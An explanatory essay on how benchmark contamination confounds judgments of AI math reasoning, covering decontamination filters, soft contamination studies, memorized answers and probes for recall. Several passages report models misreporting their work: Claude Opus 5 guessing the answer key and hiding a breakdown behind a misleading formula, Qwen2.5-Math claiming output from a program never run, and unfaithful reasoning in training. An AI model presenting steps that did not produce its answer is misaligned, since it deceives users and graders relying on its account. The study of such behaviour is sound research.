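# Benchmark contamination as a confound in judging whether AI math reasoning is genuine

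## What contamination is, and what "genuine reasoning" can mean

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes the problems later used to test it, or their answers or solutions, whether word for word or rephrased. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena testing platform, defines a benchmark as a set of test items together with a procedure that turns a model's responses into a score. For competition mathematics, the procedure is usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. Before giving that answer, a current model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that lead, or seem to lead, to the result. People read good scores and sensible-looking steps as signs that the model reasons, but a model trained on contaminated data can also produce both through recall, using an answer, solution or method stored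 from training instead of working it out from the problem.

Competition problems are especially prone to contamination. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the US national olympiad, consists each year of two 15-problem exams, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Lucky guesses are therefore rare, so a correct answer usually means that the model either solved the problem or had seen it. But three-digit answers are also easy to memorize. Worked solutions appear soon after each exam on sites such as Art of Problem Solving, and compilers of training sets collect them in bulk. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models with distracting text, notes that the 2024 AIME may overlap with the sources of NuminaMath, a public collection from which the paper's own training problems are derived.

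Whether a problem is contaminated depends on the model. The usual test is whether the problem was published before the model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, no material entered the training data. The 2025 AIME exams were held on February 6 and 12, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, trained on web pages up to May 2025, so its training data could include about three months of online discussion of the solutions. The same exams are new to Qwen2.5, an open model released in September 2024, before they were held. A stated cutoff may not cover all the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives the May date for public web data but no date for material from contractors, consenting users and Anthropic itself.

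### Three questions that come apart

Someone who asks whether a model's reasoning is genuine may be asking whether the model can solve problems of this kind, whether its written argument is valid, or whether that argument is faithful. An argument is valid if it correctly supports the answer, whatever produced it, and faithful if its steps reflect the process that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy on final answers is too weak a signal on its own, since quite different processes can yield the same output, and treats validity and faithfulness as separate things to measure.

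The first problem of the 2025 AIME is short enough to illustrate the difference. The task is to find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides 97. In base *b*, these numerals equal *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. Because *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 is greater than 16 and must be 28 or 56. So *b* is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

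Suppose a model has stored "70" alongside the question and then writes out the derivation just given. Every line is valid, but the derivation is not faithful, because the model had the answer before it started writing.

Now suppose a model tries every base from 10 to 50, finds that 21 and 49 work, and adds them. Its account is faithful, because those trials did produce the answer, but it fails as an argument because it doesn't rule out bases above 50. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) counts brute-force enumeration and pattern recognition among the ways a model can reach a correct answer without genuine mathematical reasoning.

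Ability is distinct from both. A model may flawlessly reproduce a published solution it has memorized in full, yet fail when 98 replaces 97 (*b* + 7 must then divide 55, and the only base is 48). A model that could easily solve either version may still output 70 from memory because the original was in its training data, so an unfaithful solution is poor evidence of inability.

There is little doubt that the strongest models of 2026 can solve problems at this level. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Because the graders mark full proofs, the score also supports the validity of the model's reasoning, but it gives no evidence of how the model produced any particular proof.

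### What gets in, and what a model can recall

Some test material enters training data verbatim. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish their corpus. The developers have since fixed the error. Other material enters in altered form, as paraphrases, solution fragments, discussion threads, or synthetic problems that a model generated from a benchmark item. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists these among the things that can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions.

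An equivalent problem can also exist without any copying. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research agent to search the web for problems similar to those in the 2025 contests. They found matches for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 from that year's Harvard–MIT tournament. The base problem above is one of them. Someone on Quora asked in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Another match concerns sets with the same least common multiple. Anthropic later printed an Opus 4.5 solution to the contest problem on that subject, and the solution's last line does not follow from its working. The matches were mostly for easier problems, and Balunovic and colleagues judged that they did not affect the overall results. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier draft of the Olmo study, also points out that duplicates can come from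 independent reinvention as well as from leaks. A model trained on an equivalent problem has in effect been trained on the contest problem, whether or not the equivalent was copied.

The model may retain the bare answer (70), the full solution (the paragraph with 56 in it), or the method (write the larger number as a multiple of the smaller one plus or minus a constant, then list the divisors of the constant). A bare answer is useless once the problem changes. A stored solution lets the model print a valid argument that it did not construct. A method also works on the version with 98, and applying it there is not obviously "recall".

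### Why filters miss it

Developers try to remove test material before training. Anthropic describes three filters for Opus 4.5. One deletes any document that contains five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. Another, meant for longer items, compares every run of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document with those in the benchmarks, and drops the document if more than 40% overlap. The third looks for canary strings, distinctive character sequences that benchmark authors embed so that developers can find and exclude the text. Staff then searched the remaining data for benchmark fragments. Rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had still got through.

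That is not very surprising given the design. A web page about one AIME problem holds one question-and-answer pair, not five. Canary strings help only where somebody inserted them. On the most generous reading of the overlap rule, overlap means the share of a single problem's own 20-token runs that recur in the document. A problem of 70 tokens has 51 such runs. Changing one token a third of the way through and another at two thirds leaves only 11 of them intact, about 22%, which puts the copy under the threshold.

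The problem persists in newer models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic refers readers to the same procedure and concedes that decontamination is "not an exact science". Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME and Opus 4.5 scored 92.77%, both without tools, and Anthropic attached a contamination warning to each score. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a stricter filter that looks for matching runs of only 8 words or tokens from 208 benchmarks, and acknowledges that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. The filter found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, which gives little reassurance about contamination it cannot detect.

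Spiesberger and colleagues tried to measure the rest, which they call soft contamination. They looked for semantic duplicates, training items that share the algorithmic core or logical structure of a test item, even if worded differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, into embeddings, numerical vectors that lie close together when passages have similar content. For each test item, they retrieved the nearest training items and had a language model judge which were true duplicates, checking its judgments against 190 hand-labeled pairs. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems.

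They then reproduced published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had found. The Opus 4.5 procedure removed 0.78% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because the study defined duplicates broadly. One item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another such function, which one would expect in any Python tutorial. The definition also covers training items that state a more general task or only supply the key insight. A narrower definition would give a lower figure, and the study did not measure competition mathematics. The result for the filters is harder to dismiss, since they missed nearly every duplicate that was worded differently.

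Such material can raise scores. In one experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote four variants of each item in one half of MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning problems, and mixed them into 10,000 training examples, matching their estimate of the natural rate for each item. After ten passes through the data, three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models with clean training data on the other half of the benchmark, for which the mix contained no duplicates. More concentrated training raised scores by up to 22 points, while training on text that was only close in embedding produced almost no gain. Rewritten duplicates of the ZebraLogic puzzles also barely helped, and for Olmo 3, part of the MuSR gap arose because the model with clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

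### Recalling a method or learning one

Memorized answers cannot easily explain a gain on problems that had no duplicates in the training data. The models learned something about the type of problem, and people disagree about whether that should count as reasoning.

Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school-level word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need a real search for intermediate steps to solve its fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory. On this view, heavy exposure to a kind of task is itself contamination, though a milder form than exposure to the test items. Balunovic and colleagues similarly worry that benchmarks made by altering old problems still rely on the same underlying reasoning patterns.

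One objection is that a well-prepared student approaches the 10,001st problem in the same way. Contestants work through years of past papers so that they will recognize a divisor trick, and nobody regards this as cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own project: if developers aim to include every common task in the training data, and this produces useful models, it may not matter in practice that the models generalize only to similar tasks. They answer that developers should then say openly that they have dropped the usual separation of training and test material. They add that even perfect interpolation between known cases may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

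I think much of this turns on how far a gain carries, which experiments can at least partly settle.

 

Spiesberger and colleagues checked this with a related benchmark for each target. Olmo 3's gains on MuSR did not carry over to TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, but it scored 28% there, against about 24% for random guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show a real improvement. In Python, training on duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks much like ordinary learning. There is no sharp line between recall and skill, but a method is closer to skill the less it depends on problems resembling those in training.

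Recall of answers and whole solutions is the clearer case, and it distorts judgments of both how well a model reasons and whether its written steps produce its answers. A model that reasons poorly but has memorized the material will score well and may print flawless arguments, so it looks like a strong reasoner. A model whose steps do produce its answers on unfamiliar problems may, on a familiar one, start from the memorized answer and write steps to fit it. A reader, or an automatic test of whether the answer depends on the steps, will then find the steps unfaithful. People may conclude that the model's explanations are generally unfaithful, when the cause is that it had seen that problem.

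## How a remembered answer shapes the written solution

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the problem statement and whatever steps the model has already written. The model can therefore reach its final answer in two ways. It can work the answer out from the steps, as when it has just found a probability of 109/128, the problem asks for the sum of numerator and denominator, and it writes 237. It can also recall the answer, because training has associated that problem statement with 237. In that case, the model would still write 237 even if the steps were wrong or missing.

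If the steps are correct, a reader can't tell whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it. Mistakes are more informative. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a word problem in which a hunter kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night, then three fewer cougars the next day and three times as many wolves as cougars. The model should multiply 12 cougars by three to get 36 wolves, for a total of 73 animals over both days. Instead it writes 3 × 3 = 9, adds the 12 cougars to get 21, then adds the first night's 25 and answers 46. Because the mistake carries through every line that depends on it, there is little doubt that the steps produced the wrong answer.

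When a model has stored the answer to a problem, a mistake in its written steps need not change its final answer. The model may write a false line and then continue as if it had written a true one, which is a restoration error. It may follow the false line to a false result and then jump to the right answer at the end. Or it may write no false lines because it selects steps that lead to the stored answer and leaves out whatever doesn't fit. These are signs of reconstruction, the writing of steps toward an answer the model already has, but none of them proves it.

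A restoration error by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, shows how weak the evidence of a remembered answer can be. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) includes the example. Raj has cut some bananas from a tree, leaving 100. He has eaten 70 and has twice as many in his basket, and the model must find how many the tree had at first. GPT-4o calls the number in the basket *y* and writes *y* = 2 × *y*, which is true only if *y* is zero. Two steps later it writes *y* = 2 × 70 = 140, without mentioning the earlier equation, and reaches the correct total of 310.

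The problem comes from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems. Arcuschin and colleagues think contamination likely caused the errors of this kind that they found, because their test sets include problems older than the models' training cutoffs. That shows the model could have seen the problem, but not that it used a stored answer. A simpler explanation, that the model wrote a clumsy equation for a sentence that is easy to apply correctly, fits about as well. The inference that the model used a stored answer is stronger when no charitable reading of the steps leads to the answer.

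### The divisors of 2025

The AIME solution in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is such a case. In the problem, *A* is the set of positive divisors of 2025 and *B* is a random subset of *A*. The probability that *B* is nonempty and its elements have least common multiple 2025 is *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and the task is to find *m* + *n*.

Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 exactly when the subset contains at least one multiple of 81 (3⁴) and at least one multiple of 25 (5²). Twelve of the divisors are not multiples of 81, so 2¹² = 4,096 subsets fail the first condition. Ten are not multiples of 25, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets fail the second. Eight are multiples of neither, so 2⁸ = 256 subsets fail both, and a solver who subtracts 4,096 and 1,024 has removed those 256 twice and must add them back once:

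32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

Dividing 27,904 and 32,768 by 256 gives 109/128, so the answer is 237.

Opus 4.5's thinking consists of a single line, which factors 2025. Its visible solution then uses the method above and reaches 27,904, although it attaches the two middle numbers to the wrong conditions (1,024 to the multiples of 81, 4,096 to the multiples of 25). This swap doesn't affect the result because the model subtracts both numbers. The model then makes an error that should change its final answer, subtracting 1 more for the empty set. The empty set contains no multiple of 81 and no multiple of 25, so it is one of the 256 subsets that fail both conditions, and the formula has already removed it. The model correctly checks that the resulting fraction, 27,903/32,768, is in lowest terms. Its last line then gives 27,903 + 32,768 as 237, although the sum is 60,671.

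The model had either memorized 237 or worked it out without writing down how. An addition error is not a plausible cause, since a random three-digit number would almost never match the right answer.

A model that can do a few steps of arithmetic internally could plausibly have calculated 237 without writing out the work. Every term in the count is a multiple of 256, so dividing by 256 leaves 128 − 16 − 4 + 1 = 109, and 109 + 128 = 237. The correct count, 27,904, also appears a few lines earlier in the model's text. A model trained on many AIME problems may also have learned that their answers have at most three digits, which rules out 60,671.

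Without recall, the model would have had to discard a subtraction it had just written down and built on, then reduce a different fraction from the one it had just checked, all while copying out the uncorrected numbers. It could have memorized the answer, since AIME questions and solutions had got past Anthropic's filters, but Anthropic does not say whether any of them concerned this problem. In its caption, Anthropic says only that the jump suggests memorization. That seems about right, since recall is the more likely explanation but the transcript alone can't establish it.

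Changing 2025 to another number would help show whether Opus 4.5 calculated the answer silently or remembered it, because a model that can do the calculation should still answer correctly, while a remembered 237 would be wrong. Asking for the answer with no written steps would not help much, because the model should succeed either way.

Whether the model remembered the answer or calculated it silently, its written steps are unfaithful, because they lead to 60,671 and it answered 237. If it remembered the answer, the finding shows only how it behaves on problems it has seen. If it calculated silently, the same mismatch could appear on any new problem short enough for it to solve internally, which is a more general reason to distrust its explanations.

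Anthropic also suspects recall in a larger set of cases. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of Opus 4.5's training and had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarize them and rate how concerning each summary was. On roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used in training, Opus 4.5 reasoned unfaithfully or deceptively. Typically, it settled confidently on one answer in its thinking and then gave a different one. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognized the problem and gave the correct answer even though its reasoning had reached another.

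The 1% was measured on problems Anthropic was using to train the model, so it isn't a rate for users' questions or benchmarks. It also leaves out every problem on which the remembered answer happened to match the working, because a reviewer would have seen nothing odd.

### When the remembered answer is wrong

A remembered answer is much easier to distinguish from the result of silent calculation when it is wrong, because a correct calculation would also produce the right answer. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which a model in training switches back and forth between two candidate answers. In the printed example, the model is finding the area of a triangle. It arrives at −*S*/2 = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but writes 48. It comments on the discrepancy, derives 24 again, and writes 48 again. This continues for many lines, and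 at one point the model writes that a demon has possessed it. In its final solution, it derives *S* = 24 and then gives the area as 48 cm².

The correct area is 24. Anthropic assigned rewards for this problem using a wrong label, so training had favored responses that ended in 48.

Anthropic used two tools to examine the model's internal activity on this transcript. The first, an attribution graph, traces an output back through the features that contributed to it, where a feature is an internal pattern of activity with a recognizable meaning. The graph traced the written "48" back to a feature that Anthropic calls "say 48", which was already active during the problem statement, before the model had written any steps. The second tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its descriptions of the activity at one token of the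 problem statement included "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48."

The graph is better evidence than the oracle's descriptions, which are generated text and may be inaccurate. Although this is only one transcript, it shows both routes at work on the same problem. The steps kept leading to 24, but the problem statement kept leading to 48, and the last line came from memory.

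*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar early commitment in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the study measured at every layer how likely the model would be to begin its answer with each of the ten digits if the computation stopped there. On problems the study classed as contaminated, the models tended to favor particular digits in earlier layers, while on clean problems the preference built up more gradually.

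The difference may have other causes. He and colleagues counted a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its text word for word, and they drew these problems from older AIME exams and a set called MATH-500. Their clean problems came from other sources, which may differ in difficulty and style. They describe the clean sets as newer than the models, but one model, Qwen3-8B, came out in April 2025, about two months after the 2025 AIME.

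A second experiment avoids part of this difficulty by comparing the same problems before and after training. He et al. trained a model repeatedly on problems that their detector had almost always classed as clean. The share that the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, so exposure does change how the answer forms inside the model. But the most heavily trained version could complete 78.5% of the problem texts exactly, so the internal sign is often absent even when a model has memorized the text.

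### A training label is not a leaked benchmark

The model remembered 48 from training, but not because of benchmark contamination. Anthropic intended the model to train on that problem, and training rewarded attempts that ended in 48, which made the model more likely to give that answer. A leaked AIME answer enters the training data by accident, as text on a web page, and perhaps appears only a few times in a very large body of data. Reward probably creates a stronger memory than those few appearances do. If so, thrashing shows that a strongly remembered answer can override correct working, but the memory of a leaked answer may often be too weak to do the same.

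A model can also store different material from reward training than from a leaked page. A reward for a final answer reinforces the answer and whatever steps the model happened to write, while a leaked page may contain a complete official solution. A leaked correct answer raises a model's benchmark score above its real ability, while a wrong training label lowers the score by making the model fail a problem it can solve.

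During Opus 4.5's training, a partly trained version of the model was working on an ambiguous visual puzzle and kept arguing for option F while writing E. It wrote "F as in Foxtrot", wrote E again, and finally submitted E, the expected answer, with a short justification. An automatic grader that checks only the last line would have marked this correct, and a person who saw only the short justification would have had no reason to object.

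In the April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts. This is about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which would put Opus 4.6 at around 0.03%. The model usually recovers and gives the response it had been trying to produce, but occasionally it gives up and returns something empty, such as an empty list.

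In the follow-up, Anthropic also revised the explanation and now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing. Mythos Preview also thrashes over things other than answers, such as variable names in code, where a wrong answer key can't be the cause. Thrashing is therefore a less useful sign that a model has stored the answer to a problem. In the triangle case, the argument depends on the known labeling error and the "say 48" feature. Without them, the transcript would show only that the model kept returning to 48 for some reason.

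### Memorized phrases inside a solution

Li and colleagues directly studied memorized sequences in mathematical solutions. They used OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, because they could search its training data. For a given token in a solution, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and computed the rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. A high correlation means that the model tends to assign higher probabilities to more common phrases. Two other scores measure the same correlation using how often each candidate occurs together with influential words, one for words in the problem and one for words in the model's earlier output.

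In one example from Li and colleagues, the word "pitanga" occurs six times in a list, but the model writes that it appears five times. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, and the score for the influence of the immediately preceding words is 0.81, far above the scores for the other two influences. Li and colleagues applied the method to the first faulty step in wrong solutions, which they located with a separate model that scores steps. The immediately preceding words were the strongest of the three influences for up to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task.

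Common phrases are often common because they are correct, so we can't tell from a high score alone whether the model memorized a continuation or had good reason to write it. The scores are also correlations, and Li and colleagues did not remove the phrases from the training data to see whether the errors went away.

Even so, the finding is a useful contrast. A stored answer lets a solution reach the correct result despite errors in its steps, whereas a stored phrase introduces errors that usually carry through to the result, as they did with the wolves and cougars. Memory can therefore produce a correct answer through an unfaithful solution, or leave the solution faithful but cause it to be wrong. Checking only whether "memorization" is present would not distinguish these cases.

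### The same signs without a stored answer

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has in some cases written steps to fit an answer that it probably did not remember. On a multiple-choice question about working capital, the model subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 in its thinking and got 3,300, which was not among the options. It then guessed which option the answer key had and picked J, about 3,600. It noted in its thinking that a full breakdown of the liabilities would expose the inconsistency, so it left the breakdown out and showed the user a formula that appeared to give 3,600. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally.

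This is one of the purest recorded cases of reconstruction, and the model chose the end point by guessing about the grader. In another case, the reported answer has no obvious source. When asked how likely a body of code was to compile, the model settled on 0.85 several times in its thinking and then reported 0.82. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Most of the similar cases involved estimates or numbers read off a figure, where a remembered answer is possible but there is no evidence of one.

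A cube-folding puzzle comes closer to recall. In its thinking, the model calls the puzzle a classic problem, suggests that the answer is "commonly B", and settles on B without analyzing the shape. In the visible response, it then claims that only one option keeps the diagonals consistent when the net is folded. Anthropic treats B as a guess from the puzzle's familiar look, but it may equally be a faint memory of this puzzle, or of a similar one with a different answer. Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million training episodes, and the clearest worrying pattern was confident answers that the thinking could not support, most of which concerned mathematics.

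A model can also switch between answers because it is undecided between two arguments. On a probability problem that could be read in two ways, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5, and it had an argument for each answer. The transcript looks a lot like thrashing, including the exclamations, but in the triangle case every calculation gave 24.

Anthropic's automated audit found less unfaithful thinking in Opus 5 than in its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, but this result reveals little about recall. The audit counts thinking as unfaithful if it would surprise someone who had seen only the final output. It would flag the working-capital answer, but it would miss a case where a model recalled an answer at the start, wrote plausible steps toward it in its thinking and repeated those steps to the user, because the thinking and the output would agree.

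### Why a complete memory leaves fewer traces

Most of the cases above came to light because the working and the answer disagreed. This can easily happen when a model has stored only the answer, because it must make up the steps and may get them wrong. A model that has stored a full solution doesn't need to make up any steps. On the divisor problem, it would print the two conditions, the four terms, 27,904, 109/128 and 237. A model solving the problem from scratch could print the same lines, and a grader would correctly find the argument valid.

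The published transcripts are therefore a skewed sample. They show cases where reconstruction failed, so they are little help in estimating how often it succeeds. Reconstruction is also harder to detect in stronger models, which are better at writing a valid argument toward a number they already have. If Opus 4.5 had not subtracted the empty set a second time, it would have reached 27,904/32,768, reduced the fraction and written 237. Nobody would then have had reason to publish the transcript, whether or not the model had 237 in memory from the start.

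One way to check whether a model has stored a text is to ask the model to recite it. Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on two models from early 2025, using problems from the Putnam competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro the opening words of a 1997 problem about a rectangle *ROMN* and asked for the rest. The model supplied the correct lengths, *RO* = 11 and *OM* = 5, which the prompt had not mentioned. It is hard to see how it could have inferred them. But it got the question wrong, asking for the largest possible area of a triangle, when the contest asked for the length of one side of a different triangle.

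The other example is less convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received most of a 1963 problem about a differential equation, along with a hint that part of the statement was missing. It correctly added the initial conditions, that *y* and its first *n* − 1 derivatives are zero at *x* = 1, but a good student could have guessed them. The required form of the solution, an integral from 1 to *x*, already makes *y* zero at 1, and an equation of order *n* normally needs *n* such conditions.

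A model that can recite a problem may not be able to recite its solution. It might have seen the problem without an answer, or retained the numbers but not the argument, just as Gemini lost the second half of the question. Arcuschin and colleagues did find some cases in which a model could guess a solution immediately, though not reliably. The example they cite is a 2001 problem on the value of an infinite sum. The answer is 3, which a model might guess without having memorized it.

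They suspect that a long chain of thought makes recall more likely, because the related working a model writes before answering may serve as a cue, but they say they have no evidence for this. One result from Li and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for a very simple task. When OLMo 2 had to capitalize well-known book titles, it was right 87.5% of the time if it answered directly and 26.7% of the time if it wrote out steps first. Writing out steps apparently gave it chances to make mistakes on something it could simply retrieve. A memorized proof may be different, since each line can serve as the cue for the next, and a model might be unable to produce the last line without first writing the others.

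## Testing whether a model already knows the answer

To measure whether a model has memorized a benchmark, researchers can ask it to finish every problem from its opening words, then repeat the test on problems too new for it to have seen. Getting it to finish a single Putnam problem this way is only anecdotal evidence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the full test on several mathematics benchmarks in *Reasoning or Memorization?* because they suspected that contamination explained some odd results from training Qwen models.

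### Completing the question

Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's text and let it continue freely. They then checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether it included the correct answer.

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* can be any divisor of 24 except 1. When given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of about the same size, made up a different question about divisors and answered that.

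Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, completed the wording of 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% exactly and answered 2.4% correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the 100 problems in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model.

The completion rates are better evidence than the answer rates. Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 in this setup even when given whole problems, so its 2.4% on fragments is weak evidence. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a fairer baseline, and it answered 43.6% of the whole problems and 15.0% of the fragments. The LiveMathBench answer rates have a similar limitation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2% of the fragments but only 7% of the whole problems.

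Two years of the AIME make a closer comparison because the format is the same. Given the full text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 5 of the 30 from the 2025 exam, which was held after the model's release. Given only the first 40% of the text, it still answered 4 from 2024 but none from 2025. These counts are small, but average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem follows the same pattern, falling only from 18.3% to 14.2% for 2024 but from 6.9% to zero for 2025.

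One of the 2024 problems begins "Find the number of triples of nonnegative integers (*a*, *b*, *c*) satisfying". From that fragment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the two missing conditions, that *a* + *b* + *c* = 300 and that *a*²*b* + *a*²*c* + *b*²*a* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* + *c*²*b* = 6,000,000. It then wrote a Python program to search for the triples, wrote "601" as the program's output although nothing had run the program, and gave the correct answer, 601.

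There is a short way to get 601. Given the first condition, the second is equivalent to (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100. Fixing any one of them at 100 leaves 201 triples, and the three cases together count (100, 100, 100) three times, so the total is 603 − 2 = 601. None of this appears in the model's solution. The search that the model described did not produce the 601, and a model that could reproduce 6,000,000 from memory could presumably reproduce 601 too.

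Completing a problem shows that a model has stored its text, but not that it relies on that memory when given the whole question. A failure to complete the text shows even less, because the result depends on how the tester presents the fragment. When Wu and colleagues put the fragments in Qwen's chat format, which marks text as a message from a user, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered from 60% of the text dropped from 53.6% to 20.2%. Later training can also weaken such signals. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text, but the finished model completed only 7.4%.

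Rephrasing is a more basic obstacle, because a model that learned a problem in other words can't be expected to reproduce the original wording. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tested the reverse case by rewording problems that a Qwen2.5-Math model had trained on and asking it to complete the new text. They gave it the first 40% of each problem and 16 tries. For problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, rewording reduced the overlap between the model's best try and the true text from 0.62 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

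### Forcing an immediate answer

Lan and colleagues therefore designed the Zero-CoT Probe, which tests for a stored link between a question and its answer, regardless of the wording. CoT stands for chain of thought.

First, the tester makes the model answer immediately. With an open model, the tester can start the reply with "The final answer is" and an opened answer box, so the model's next token has to begin the answer. With a closed model, the tester can only instruct the model to give the boxed answer and nothing else. The share of problems the model gets right this way is its no-reasoning accuracy.

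The tester then repeats the procedure on variants that have new wording and numbers but require the same steps. In one original problem, Jack has a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch, and the average number of pages per book is 160. In the variant, Emily has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, and the average is 270. A model that calculates the answer without writing out the steps should do about equally well on both problems, while a model that has memorized "160" has an advantage only on the original.

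On 700 problems from MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 49.3% on the originals and 31.3% on the variants. The problems came from MATH's training set, which the model's developers had said they used. The result therefore checks that the probe can detect known exposure, but it is not evidence of a leaked test. When Lan and colleagues reworded the originals but kept the numbers, the model still scored 43.1%, so it retained most of its advantage over the variants despite the rewording that had made the text-completion test fail.

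The probe was also run on GSM1k, a set of school-level problems released after the model's training cutoff. The model scored 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the variants, not a detectable difference.

A gap could also arise if the variants are harder. People who write problems often choose numbers that work out neatly, and a program that replaces them may not. Untidy arithmetic could matter a lot to a model that can't write out its steps, though it matters little to one that can. Human raters judged 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult, but only one person rated each pair, and raters with pencil and paper might not notice harder arithmetic. The GSM1k result is more reassuring because people wrote those original problems too, and renumbering them made no clear difference.

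Lan and colleagues ran a similar check on Omni-MATH, a harder collection of olympiad-level problems. They trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on six rewordings of each problem in one half of the collection. The probe showed a clear gap on that half and almost none on the other. If the gap had arisen because the variants were harder, it would have appeared on both halves.

### From a gap to a confidence score

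To judge whether a gap in accuracy could be chance, Lan and colleagues look only at the pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the model had no advantage on the originals, these pairs should split about evenly. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as favorable to the originals as the one observed, assuming no advantage. They convert it into a score called Contamination Confidence, *C*:

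BF = 1 / (−*e* · *p* · ln *p*)

*C* = BF / (BF + 1)

BF is an upper bound on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the model is contaminated than if it isn't. The first formula gives this bound for a *p*-value of at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Above that, BF is 1 and *C* is 0.5.

If *p* = 0.01, its natural logarithm is −4.605, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.125. BF is then about 8, and *C* is 8/9, or about 0.89. If *p* = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, *C* is only about 0.71.

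The 0.89 probability that the benchmark leaked assumes that contamination was as likely as not before anyone ran the test. With a prior probability of 10%, the same BF of 8 gives 0.47, and with a prior of 90% it gives 0.99. A prior of one half is too low for a famous benchmark that has been on the web for years and too high for a contest held last week. Since BF is an upper bound, 0.89 is the most that the evidence could justify even with a prior of one half.

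The same assumption means *C* can't fall below 0.5. A model that does worse on the originals than on the variants still gets 0.5, so the score can't be evidence that a benchmark is clean. The table gives *C* and no-reasoning accuracy for some of the models Lan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Problems | Originals | Variants | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
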